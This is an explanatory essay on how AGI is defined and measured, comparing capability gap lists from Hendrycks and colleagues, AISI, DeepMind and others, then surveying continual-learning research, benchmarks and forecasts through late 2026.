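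Chollet, who reviewed ARC Prize's analysis of Astra, had proposed in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize took a consistent position in September 2026, calling Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Chollet's criterion is a sensible guide to research. Its weakness as a definition is that it doesn't specify which abilities are still missing, so only a new test can reveal them.

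Some critics object to the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the benchmarks may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The Tiny Recursive Model's results are a reason to take that concern seriously for the grid puzzles.

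Others accept the achievement but question how far it extends. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) felt vindicated that an OpenAI model builds symbolic models of its surroundings, which he had advocated for nearly a decade, but said the key question was how robust that ability is. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra give this some support. Users reported that it interrupted long tasks with odd questions and repeated steps in loops, and thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged it very intelligent but very poor at working out what its user wanted. The player of an ARC-AGI-3 game also has to discover the goal, but each game has only one goal and confirms when the player reaches it.

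## Lists of what current systems lack

Chollet's criterion uncovers missing abilities one test at a time. Other researchers have tried to list them all in advance. If their lists are complete and largely agree, researchers probably know which abilities are needed but not how to produce them. Large differences between the lists, or omissions that turn out to matter, would mean that part of the obstacle is not knowing which abilities are needed.

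### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit list. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

Hendrycks and colleagues turned this into a list using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis. In factor analysis, researchers look for tests on which the same people tend to do well and attribute the pattern to a shared ability. CHC theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as working memory, and those into many narrow ones, such as spatial scanning. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and weighted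 each at 10 per cent.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
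| **Total (%)** | **27** | **57** |

Memory storage means learning from recent experience and retaining what was learned. A tester might ask the system for the name of a person it met yesterday or the ending of a novel draft it read the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks like these instead of a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a system by hand, but two graders may give it different total scores.

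Hendrycks and colleagues score systems on ten abilities worth 10 points each, so a system that is perfect at everything except memory storage scores 90 per cent. They use this case to warn against relying on the total, because such a system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it. GPT-5 scores 57 per cent, and perfect memory storage alone would raise it to 67. Of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4, ten came from seeing and hearing, seven from reasoning and six from mathematics. None came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

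No comparable scores appear to exist for the models of 2026. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, still took its scores from the original table. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, compares newer models on a dashboard described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, but the dashboard uses a different measure, averaging existing benchmarks for text, vision and risk.

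### What each gap would take to close

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, asked how hard it would be to close each gap. Adam Khoja is one of the authors of the definition. He and Hiscott sort advances into three sizes:

- ordinary research and engineering;
- a "standard breakthrough", on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024;
- a paradigm shift, on the scale of the pretrained transformer.

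This is a direct claim about implementation knowledge, since researchers more or less know how to close a gap that needs only ordinary engineering. Khoja and Hiscott put almost everything in that category. GPT-5 loses 32 points in the six areas where they expect ordinary engineering to be enough, and another 10 in memory storage, which they think needs a standard breakthrough. The last missing point is in general knowledge, which they don't discuss. They don't think any gap needs a paradigm shift.

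Their evidence varies in strength. In audio, the startup Sesame AI already had better voice models than the largest companies, so the method existed and those companies had given it low priority. Hallucination, in which a model states invented facts, is a similar case. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts, but Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often.

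For visual reasoning, they rely on the trend in scores on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent in 2025, while people average 88.9 per cent. They also suspect that much of the remaining weakness in reasoning comes from poor visual perception. On an IQ test made of visual patterns, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the problems as text.

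Khoja and Hiscott's weakest case is world modelling, meaning the ability to judge whether the events in a video are physically possible. The best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, a test of this ability, so there was neither a successful method nor a trend of improvement. Khoja and Hiscott said they would not be surprised if ordinary engineering brought large improvements, because general progress helps with many tasks at once. They acknowledged that Yann LeCun and others think more fundamental advances may be necessary. Treating this gap as an ordinary engineering problem is a bet that scale will supply the ability, and it doesn't show that anyone knows how to produce it.

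### The forecast a year later

Khoja gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. Memory storage is worth 10 points, so a model must earn more than half of them to score above 95. His forecast therefore depends on a breakthrough in memory storage, the only one he thinks is still needed.

It is too early to judge the dates, but there is some evidence about the individual gaps. Models quickly got better at reasoning about visual puzzles. In October 2025 they were still below human level on ARC-AGI, and by September 2026 the best had nearly mastered even its games.

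The evidence on spatial memory is less clear. MindCube tests whether a model can work out the layout of a scene from a few photographs. Khoja and Hiscott reported that GPT-4o scored 38.8 per cent and GPT-5 scored 59.7. In July 2026, Epoch AI still described frontier models as far below people, who score about 95 per cent on a subset of the questions. Epoch AI copies its results from a public leaderboard that includes many small research models, so those results may not reflect the newest systems. Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* reports 93.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, but on the company's own 80-question test, which is too small and too different from MindCube to settle whether current systems still fall short.

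On world modelling, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that some video generators were beginning to learn how the physical world works, though robots still struggled in unstructured surroundings. Memory storage has changed least. The consultancy Forrester reported in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that GPT-6 Astra can teach itself during a session but loses what it has learned when the session ends. This fits Khoja's view that memory storage is the hardest gap.

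His reliance on trends is open to question. In *An Alternative Way to Forecast AGI*, shash42 (2025) also counts the capabilities still missing, but argues that progress comes in jumps. Scores rise sharply once researchers work out how to make a model learn something, and the size of one jump does little to predict when the next will come. On this view, even an accurate list of missing capabilities can be a poor guide to when systems will gain them.

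### Lists from AISI and DeepMind

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) started from work instead of psychology. For the report summarised in AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, it asked experts inside and outside the institute what prevents language models from automating most cognitive labour. It mostly interviewed people who expect continued scaling of these models to be enough for AGI, because it wanted to study barriers in the fairly near future. It warns that the result does not represent the full range of expert opinion. The report identifies eight limitations, and the summary describes them under six headings:

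- tasks whose results are hard to verify;
- tasks that take people a long time;
- messy, realistic environments, such as a vending machine business that Anthropic's Claude ran without making a profit;
- reliability, including hallucination and overconfidence;
- adaptability, or learning on the job;
- original insight of scientific value.

AISI often explains what causes a limitation, and most of the causes concern methods. Models lag on tasks whose results are hard to check, because researchers cannot easily produce a reward for them. The same problem limited DeepSeek's training on writing. Hallucination may partly result from training that rewards confident answers. On long tasks, AISI cites research by the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of software tasks models could complete doubled about every seven months. METR has since reported much faster growth after 2024.

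Some of the experts thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after deployment. This is notable because the group was chosen largely for its confidence in scaling, though the experts who said it may not have shared that confidence.

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 again draws on psychology. Enterprise DNA (2026) lists the framework's eight basic abilities as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and executive functions, and its two composite abilities as problem-solving and social cognition. According to the newsletter arxiviq, DeepMind compares a system with a representative sample of people and reports a profile of these abilities instead of adding them up.

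DeepMind described the abilities on its list before it had tests for all of them. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) said that the field lacked empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence and announced a public competition to build the evaluations. Until somebody builds a test for an ability such as metacognition, it is hard to tell whether its description is precise enough to guide research.

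### Twenty-three constraints

The longest list is by Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, drew on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and used science fiction to suggest further candidates. He began with thirty, merged those that overlapped, and kept 23 in eight clusters. To stay on the list, a constraint had to be necessary for any general intelligence and not just a human one, and had to have support from at least two independent traditions. He examines six in depth:

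- symbol grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to;
- causal reasoning;
- embodiment;
- cultural transmission;
- institutional intelligence, which is spread across many people and their rules;
- incentive compatibility, which involves modelling agents who have private information and conflicting interests.

Bakshi lists properties a system must have rather than things it must be able to do, so many of his entries are not capability ideas in the sense used here. For example, "continuity of identity" would be hard to test. But he also makes five predictions, each tied to a family of benchmarks and a result that would refute it.

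Bakshi argues that the constraints belong to different levels of description and that none reduces to another, so no single advance in architecture can produce AGI. But two abilities can be irreducible to each other and still have a common cause, as when one training method gave GPT-3 both translation and arithmetic. To support his conclusion, Bakshi would need to show that no single method can satisfy several constraints, which does not follow from their belonging to different levels of description.

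### How far the lists agree

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, produced an earlier account with a panel of 24 researchers. The Decoder reported that the panel found current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously, and lack the structured memory of events that people have. The panel also found gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the real world. The table shows the most similar entries side by side.

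| Gap | Hendrycks and colleagues | AISI | DeepMind | AAAI panel | Bakshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting learning | memory storage | adaptability | learning, memory | continual learning, memory of events | layered learning |
| Pursuing a long task | planning | long tasks | executive functions | long-term planning | time horizon |
| Physical world | judging videos | – | perception | causal reasoning, real-world interaction | grounding, causal reasoning, embodiment |
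| Other people | theory of mind | messy environments | social cognition | – | social intelligence |
| Original ideas | – | original insight | – | – | – |

Agreement is clearest on lasting learning, which appears on every list. Khoja, AISI and the AAAI panel all describe it as missing from current systems, not just weak. By the argument at the start of this section, it's the best candidate for an ability that researchers can describe but not produce.

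The agreement among the five lists is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Hendrycks and colleagues and DeepMind both started from the psychology of individual people, so their lists would probably have overlapped regardless of what machines lacked. Bengio contributed to both the Hendrycks definition and the AAAI report's chapter on AGI.

Similar names can refer to different abilities too. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning one point in a hundred, and their example is arranging flights for a 14-day trip to three cities. AISI uses a similar term for staying on track for days or weeks and correcting one's own mistakes, so a model could earn the point for planning and still lack the ability AISI describes.

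Lists written for other purposes differ more. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* names novel research and leading a company as important skills in which models are weaker than human experts, while Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out specialised skills of economic value. Forrester requires only three abilities (teaching oneself, collaborating and building tools) and on that basis declared in September 2026 that a barely competent AGI had arrived. Marcus disputed a similar claim about Astra. According to Forrester, he based his argument on ten requirements he had named for a bet, not on the definition he had helped to write, which is the most explicit of these lists.

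### Whether the weights mean anything

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the ten abilities a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects to weighting them equally. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed earns nine points, the same as for 90 per cent on general knowledge, even if it remembers nothing between sessions. Reynolds doubts that such a system could count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the related criticism that an average lets strong abilities hide the weak ones that limit a system.

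GPT-5's overall score depends heavily on the choice of average. The ordinary mean of its ten scores is 57 per cent. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is zero because one of the scores is zero. Neither is obviously right, since the ordinary mean makes amnesia count as a minor fault and the geometric mean gives GPT-5 the same score as a system that can do nothing.

Even the number of abilities is partly a choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* explains that the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also worked on the definition, had listed sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. McGrew's list also treats the storage and retrieval of memories as one ability, while the definition counts them as two. Merging them, with storage and retrieval each given half the weight of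 the merged ability, would leave nine abilities. This would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 61 per cent, and the maximum score for a system without memory storage from 90 to about 94 per cent.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory and gets a very different measure:

G = 0.5 × (mean of the cognitive scores) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

A system with perfect cognitive scores and no body gets 50 per cent under this formula, though it could reach 100 under the definition.

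Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable, and recommend reporting the full profile of scores. Most of these objections affect claims about how close a system is to AGI but don't change the list of gaps, since GPT-5 has no memory storage under any weighting. The dispute over whether general intelligence requires a body is more serious, because it concerns which abilities belong on the list.

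### People as a template

Another difficulty is that human tests can be less informative about machines than about people. In people, scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together, so a test of one skill gives some information about others. An adult who can do calculus can nearly always remember yesterday's conversation, but GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics and 0 in memory storage. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the dispute over whether language models are generally intelligent has divided along the same lines as psychologists' older dispute about a general factor in human intelligence.

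Hendrycks and colleagues respond to this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, so that a system cannot easily use one strength to cover for a weakness. Developers often use working memory to cover for missing long-term memory, for instance, by putting a whole body of documents into the prompt. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that somebody still has to decide how to adapt each human test and what kind of memory to allow. The definition also leaves unclear whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

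Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people, so it is likely to miss any that nearly everyone has to the same degree. Almost all adults can set some goals for themselves and notice when a task no longer makes sense, and tests designed to rank people have little reason to measure this. A machine could lack such an ability without scoring lower on those tests. Bakshi's rule that each constraint must be necessary for any intelligence addresses the opposite risk, of including human features that a machine doesn't need. Both risks are hard to rule out because people are the only example of general intelligence.

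### Something missing that nobody can name

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman doubts that anyone has the right list. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published in Second Thoughts in August 2025, he wrote of current systems, which he did not consider AGI, "I dunno what's missing, but something is". He had himself suggested memory, continual learning, judgement and insight, but considered all four debatable.

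Newman's main worry is that such words are crude labels. "Sample efficiency", for example, means learning from few examples. People show it when they learn to drive in under 100 hours, infer a rule from two grids, settle into a new job, or spot the trick that solves a mathematical problem. Newman asks whether these are the same skill. If they are not, a laboratory could build one, announce it had solved sample efficiency, and then find it still lacked the other three. He raises the same question about long projects, and suspects that nobody has a good understanding of which skills a month of work requires that a day of work does not.

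Newman compares AI with computer graphics in the 1980s and 1990s. Each year's films looked impressively real to him until the next year's added something, such as better hair, and made the old ones look like cartoons. His example from AI is GPT-5, the first version of ChatGPT to decide whether a question needed long thought. By many accounts it often chose badly. Users had previously made that choice themselves, so they had little reason to notice that the models couldn't make it well.

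He doubted that models could learn anything really new from examples in a prompt, because they failed at ARC-AGI puzzles. Models have since scored higher on those puzzles, which weakens this part of his evidence. But ARC Prize has repeatedly changed its test, which fits his general argument.

Newman's view is hard to refute because any list might be incomplete, but for the same reason it gives laboratories little to act on. The view would be stronger if a system scored close to 100 per cent on the definition and still could not do ordinary jobs, but no system has scored high enough to test this.

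### What the AAAI survey asked

Surveys could in principle show which kind of knowledge researchers think is missing. The best-known recent one accompanied the AAAI (2025) report, published that March. Of its 475 respondents, 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a corporate research group. About a fifth were students. TechSpot reported that 76 per cent thought adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

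The result is evidence against relying on scale alone, but it reflects what respondents thought before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. It also doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, because a researcher who thinks the field lacks a method for continual learning would answer "unlikely", and so would one who thinks nobody knows what general intelligence consists of. In van der Weij's wording, the question was about scaling "current approaches", which leaves open how large a change would count as a new approach.

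In the survey's section on reasoning, which slightly over half of the respondents chose to answer, 61.8 per cent estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and representations. These estimates are opinions about how to produce an ability the respondents already had in mind.

In the part on evaluation, 75 per cent of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was impeding research. The most common answer for the biggest challenge, chosen by 40 per cent, was a lack of suitable evaluation methods. These results give some support to the view that the field has not specified its goals well enough, because an ability that nobody can test is only partly specified. But researchers who know exactly which ability they want would likely give the same answers if they could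 not tell whether a new method had produced it.

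## Continual learning: an agreed gap without an agreed method

Continual learning, or lasting learning from experience, was the only gap that appeared on every list. A system must also keep its earlier abilities as it learns. Researchers have known the main obstacle to this since 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen showed that training a neural network on a second task could erase what it had learned from the first. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test for AI agents, dates the broader goal to the 1990s, when researchers began to want systems whose earlier learning would make later learning easier.

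Developers still freeze a language model's weights when they release it. Nothing a user says in one conversation changes the weights used in the next.

### Forgetting with one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight, w. The error on task A is (w − 1)², and the error on task B is (w + 1)². Training on A moves w to 1. Training on B then moves w to −1, which raises the error on A from 0 to (−1 − 1)² = 4. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because training on B reduces only the error on B, regardless of what happens to the error on A.

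One remedy is to add a penalty for leaving the old value. Training on B then minimises

(w + 1)² + λ(w − 1)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at w = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1).

| λ | Final w | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

No value of λ brings both errors to zero. This trade-off is called the stability–plasticity dilemma, because a system has to change enough to learn but not so much that it forgets. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* traces the dilemma to Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s.

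A network with more weights can often fit both tasks. Suppose task A requires w₁ = 1 and task B requires w₁ + w₂ = −1. After training on A, the weights are (1, 0). Ordinary training on B lowers both equally, to (0, −1), which solves B but leaves an error of 1 on A. If training changes only w₂, the weights end at (1, −2) and both errors are zero. Many of the methods below are ways to find such a change among billions of weights.

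### Protecting what a network knows

Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the training for new ones. In a model with one weight, and with equal numbers of old and new examples, it gives the same result as a penalty with λ = 1. In a larger network, it can find weights that suit both tasks, because training measures the error on both. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* lists replay among the workarounds that AI companies already use. However, it requires storing the old data and training on it again. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, recalls that this came to seem impractical as tasks grew more numerous and complex.

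Elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, uses a separate penalty for each weight instead of old data:

error on B + λ Σ_i F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i* is the value of weight i after the old task, and F_i estimates how much changing the weight would harm that task. In the two-weight example, F is positive for w₁ and zero for w₂, so training moves only w₂ and solves both tasks. As tasks accumulate, more weights matter to at least one of them, so fewer can change freely to learn a new task.

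Lampinen thinks that scale and pretraining have greatly reduced the problem. Language models go through several stages of training on very different data, which would not work if each stage erased the last. Much of the earlier research used small networks, and wider networks forget less, partly because the changes that different tasks require overlap less. Apparent forgetting can also be shallow, with the old knowledge still present in the early layers and recoverable by retraining the output layer. But Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more, so the effect of size is not settled. In *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) said the field lacked a theory of when and why continual learning fails, and proposed one for wide networks.

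### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard networks trained on a long sequence of tasks gradually got worse at learning new ones. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a small number of little-used units to random starting values during ordinary training, so that the network has fresh units to learn with.

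According to Lampinen, common techniques such as normalisation and steadily pulling the weights towards zero also reduce the loss substantially. Some researchers attribute the loss to the artificially abrupt switches between tasks in these experiments and expect less of it when the environment changes gradually.

In an interview summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Resetting idle units addresses lost plasticity, but it would not by itself stop task B from overwriting the weight that task A needs. Sutton's claim therefore depends on ideas beyond the reset, and on whether they work in networks as large as today's language models.

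### Writing new knowledge into a language model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method in industry, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. According to Transformer, it works for small updates but not for larger changes in skill. Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives the network many memory slots and trains only a few of those that the new material uses. This resembles the two-weight example because most stored knowledge sits in weights that the training doesn't change.

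Other methods give the model some control over its own training. SEAL, a self-adapting language model that Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, writes its own training data and learns from it. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) builds on SEAL by having a model write instructions for which of its parameters to change. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for absorbing the current text and penalises it for forgetting earlier texts.

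Google's Titans, from December 2024, places a small memory network beside a frozen main model. The small network changes its weights during use, whenever the input is surprising. Google followed it in November 2025 with Nested Learning, in which different parts of a network change at different speeds. Lampinen suspects something like this may be necessary, because language models have a hard boundary between what is in the prompt and what is in the weights, whereas brains learn over every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime.

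*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another. The models could easily recite a new fact but were less able to use it, so a test that only checks recall can overestimate what a model has learned. Varied examples helped more than strict repetition.

Researchers at Georgia Tech built Synapse, a method in which a second language model turns news into articles, questions, and right and wrong answers for training. Inc. Russia reports that they tested it on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, so the models could not have seen the answers before. Gemma 3 answered 79 per cent of questions correctly with Synapse and 54 per cent with another method, while Llama 3.1 scored 74 per cent with Synapse and 63 per cent with the other method. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact numbers, such as the wind speed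 of an invented hurricane, and looking the number up in a database still worked better. The researchers have not yet tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them directly, without training. The best result, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), was a rise from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on held-out mathematics problems. Five of the eight reported sessions ended with the model withdrawing its edit. Every session also started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, which continual learning requires.

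### What products do instead

*Continual Learning Exam* describes both kinds of learning with one equation:

(θ_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(θ_n, s_n, e_n)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the system stores outside them, e for its latest experience, and U_n for the procedure that updates the system. In current products θ stays fixed and only s changes, in one of three main ways:

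- A long context puts the record of past work in the prompt. Several models accept one to two million tokens.
- Notes are text files that the model writes for itself, including instructions for repeating a task, which the software adds to later prompts.
- Retrieval searches a store of documents and inserts whatever seems relevant.

People can read, correct and delete stored text, and keep each user's text separate. It also still works when the company replaces the model. But it takes up space in the prompt, and it affects an answer only if the software finds it and the model uses it properly, whereas knowledge in the weights is available without a search.

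Stored text can interfere with other text, much as new training interferes with old. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) observes that examples of different tasks can disrupt one another inside a single prompt, even though no weights change. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how retrieval gets worse over long use as outdated and low-quality entries build up. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) notes that summaries carried from one session to the next get worse each time the software condenses them. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that when a language model keeps merging its notes, they help at first, then become less useful, and eventually leave the system worse off than if it had no memory.

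### Tests of notes and weights

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tried to separate learning from existing skill. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

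Each system runs once with its history and once starting afresh on every question. The normalised gain is

g = (r_history − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

where r is the average reward. Suppose an agent without its history uses 9 of its 15 queries, for a reward of 0.4, and with its history uses 6, for a reward of 0.6. If the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.2/0.6, or 33 per cent. A model that was already good at databases would get a high reward but no gain unless it also learned.

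The highest gain was only 25.4 per cent, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with just the full history in its prompt. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2 per cent. ACE, which maintains a written playbook, gained 8.6 per cent and was the most expensive system to run. Systems often kept early conclusions even after feedback showed they were wrong. All of these systems kept their weights fixed, so the result only compares workarounds.

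*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared both approaches under the same rules, mostly on Qwen3-8B, and found that the best method depended on what had changed. Two methods, GEPA and ACE, rewrote the prompt, two others compressed context, and four changed the weights. Those four included GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, and self-distillation, which trains the model on new material while pulling its outputs towards those of its previous version.

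| What changed | Worked best | Worked badly |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, across three unrelated tasks | self-distillation | prompt rewriting, which lost its gains on earlier tasks |
| Individual facts in Wikipedia | GRPO, with small gains and little damage to other facts | self-distillation, which corrupted unchanged facts |
| Trends in company filings used to predict share prices | self-distillation and one compression method | prompt rewriting and GRPO |

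GEPA improved by almost 40 per cent on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain when training moved on to biology. Self-distillation finished the same sequence at or above its starting level on all three subjects, but on Wikipedia its score for unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, at only 0.24 out of 1, and its score for unchanged facts also fell.

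In a fourth experiment, agents carried out chains of dependent steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Prompt rewriting helped here, with an ACE playbook raising a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Training on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from zero to 40 per cent, but the trained model completed only 6.7 per cent of ten-step chains. The methods might rank differently with larger models.

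These results suggest that continual learning involves several abilities, which may need different methods. Self-distillation preserves what a model already knows, which helps when that knowledge is still true and hurts when it isn't, so some researchers want to combine approaches. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) proposes using the prompt and an external memory for fast learning, and changing the weights only occasionally.

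### The dispute over how hard it is

Dwarkesh Patel made the problem central to the debate in June 2025, when he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that researchers would not solve within a few years. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a LessWrong post that collects forecasts, gives 2032 as his median date for an AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work. As an example of such learning, he described a video editor who, after six months, understands Patel's preferences, channel and audience.

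In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that laboratories were paying for practice environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He found it confusing that some people approved of this spending while expecting human-like learners soon, since a system that learned as people do would pick up such skills at work. The argument is suggestive, but a laboratory might buy the environments because they are useful now, even if it expects such learners soon.

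Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the summer of 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". In December his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

Other commentators doubt that weights need to change at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in February 2026 that notes and context would be good enough, and that this would be clear within the year. He pointed out that companies release better models every few months, so anyone who had trained private knowledge into an old model would have to repeat the training or keep using the old model. The policy writer Dean Ball described a new project that would need a data-processing step, which Claude Opus 4.6 found in an unrelated project from two months earlier. He could not see how this differed from learning on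 the job. *When Memories Get Good* also predicts steady improvement, because newer models are better at ignoring notes that don't apply.

*Are we in a continual learning overhang* is similarly optimistic but for the opposite reason, arguing that learning through weights may be closer than most people assume. The founders of Engram, which works on memory, agree with Patel about the obstacle. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, co-founder Jessy Lin says the bottleneck in making models more useful is understanding new and changing contexts, and that raw intelligence is not really the problem.

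### Douglas's prediction in December 2026

Douglas's prediction does not appear to have come true. No laboratory seems to have announced a general solution by December 2026, and research that autumn still treated the problem as open. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) said in October that agents could not reliably improve from experience over long deployments. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said superintelligence would probably arrive by 2036, but that if it did not, the most likely reason would include a failure to solve continual learning.

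*Continual Learning Exam* gives the best recent measurement. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments from one job in a field such as finance or healthcare. Later assignments build on earlier ones, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The agents kept notes and other material, but their weights did not change. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks. Feedback and a second attempt raised the typical agent's score by only 5.3 points.

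The prediction's wording leaves some room for argument. A programmer whose agent remembers last month's project might call that satisfying, and Mowshowitz and Ball nearly do, but these systems still couldn't do the work of Patel's video editor. Even researchers who study the subject disagree widely in their forecasts. In the small survey that accompanies the LessWrong forecasts, five of seven respondents put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years below 50 per cent, but the answers to each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points.

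### What a system should remember

The one-weight example assumed that both tasks mattered. If task A never returns, the best value is w = −1, and keeping any of the old learning only adds error. If a fraction p of future work is task A, the average error is lowest at w = 2p − 1, which corresponds to a penalty of λ = p/(1 − p). The best penalty is 1 when p = 0.5 and about 0.11 when p = 0.1. Choosing λ therefore means forecasting what the system will need, and even a better algorithm can't do that without some information about the system's future work.

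Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally in *To Retain or to Adapt?*. They say the field has mostly assumed, often without stating it, that a learner should retain everything and behave as if it had trained on all its tasks together. The Wikipedia experiment shows the problem with that assumption, since a good learner has to drop the old fact and keep related facts.

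Employees constantly have to guess how broadly to apply an instruction. A manager who asks for a shorter report may mean this report, all reports, or only reports to her. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) describes a way for users to say in words what a model's memory should keep. This helps when the user knows in advance what it should keep, but much of an experienced colleague's value comes from remembering things nobody asked them to remember.

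It also matters whom a system learns from. Transformer notes that if a model updated its weights after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. One respondent to the LessWrong survey thought laboratories had not introduced continual learning because they can't control what users will write. Learning separately for each user would limit the damage, but then what the system learned from one user could not help another.

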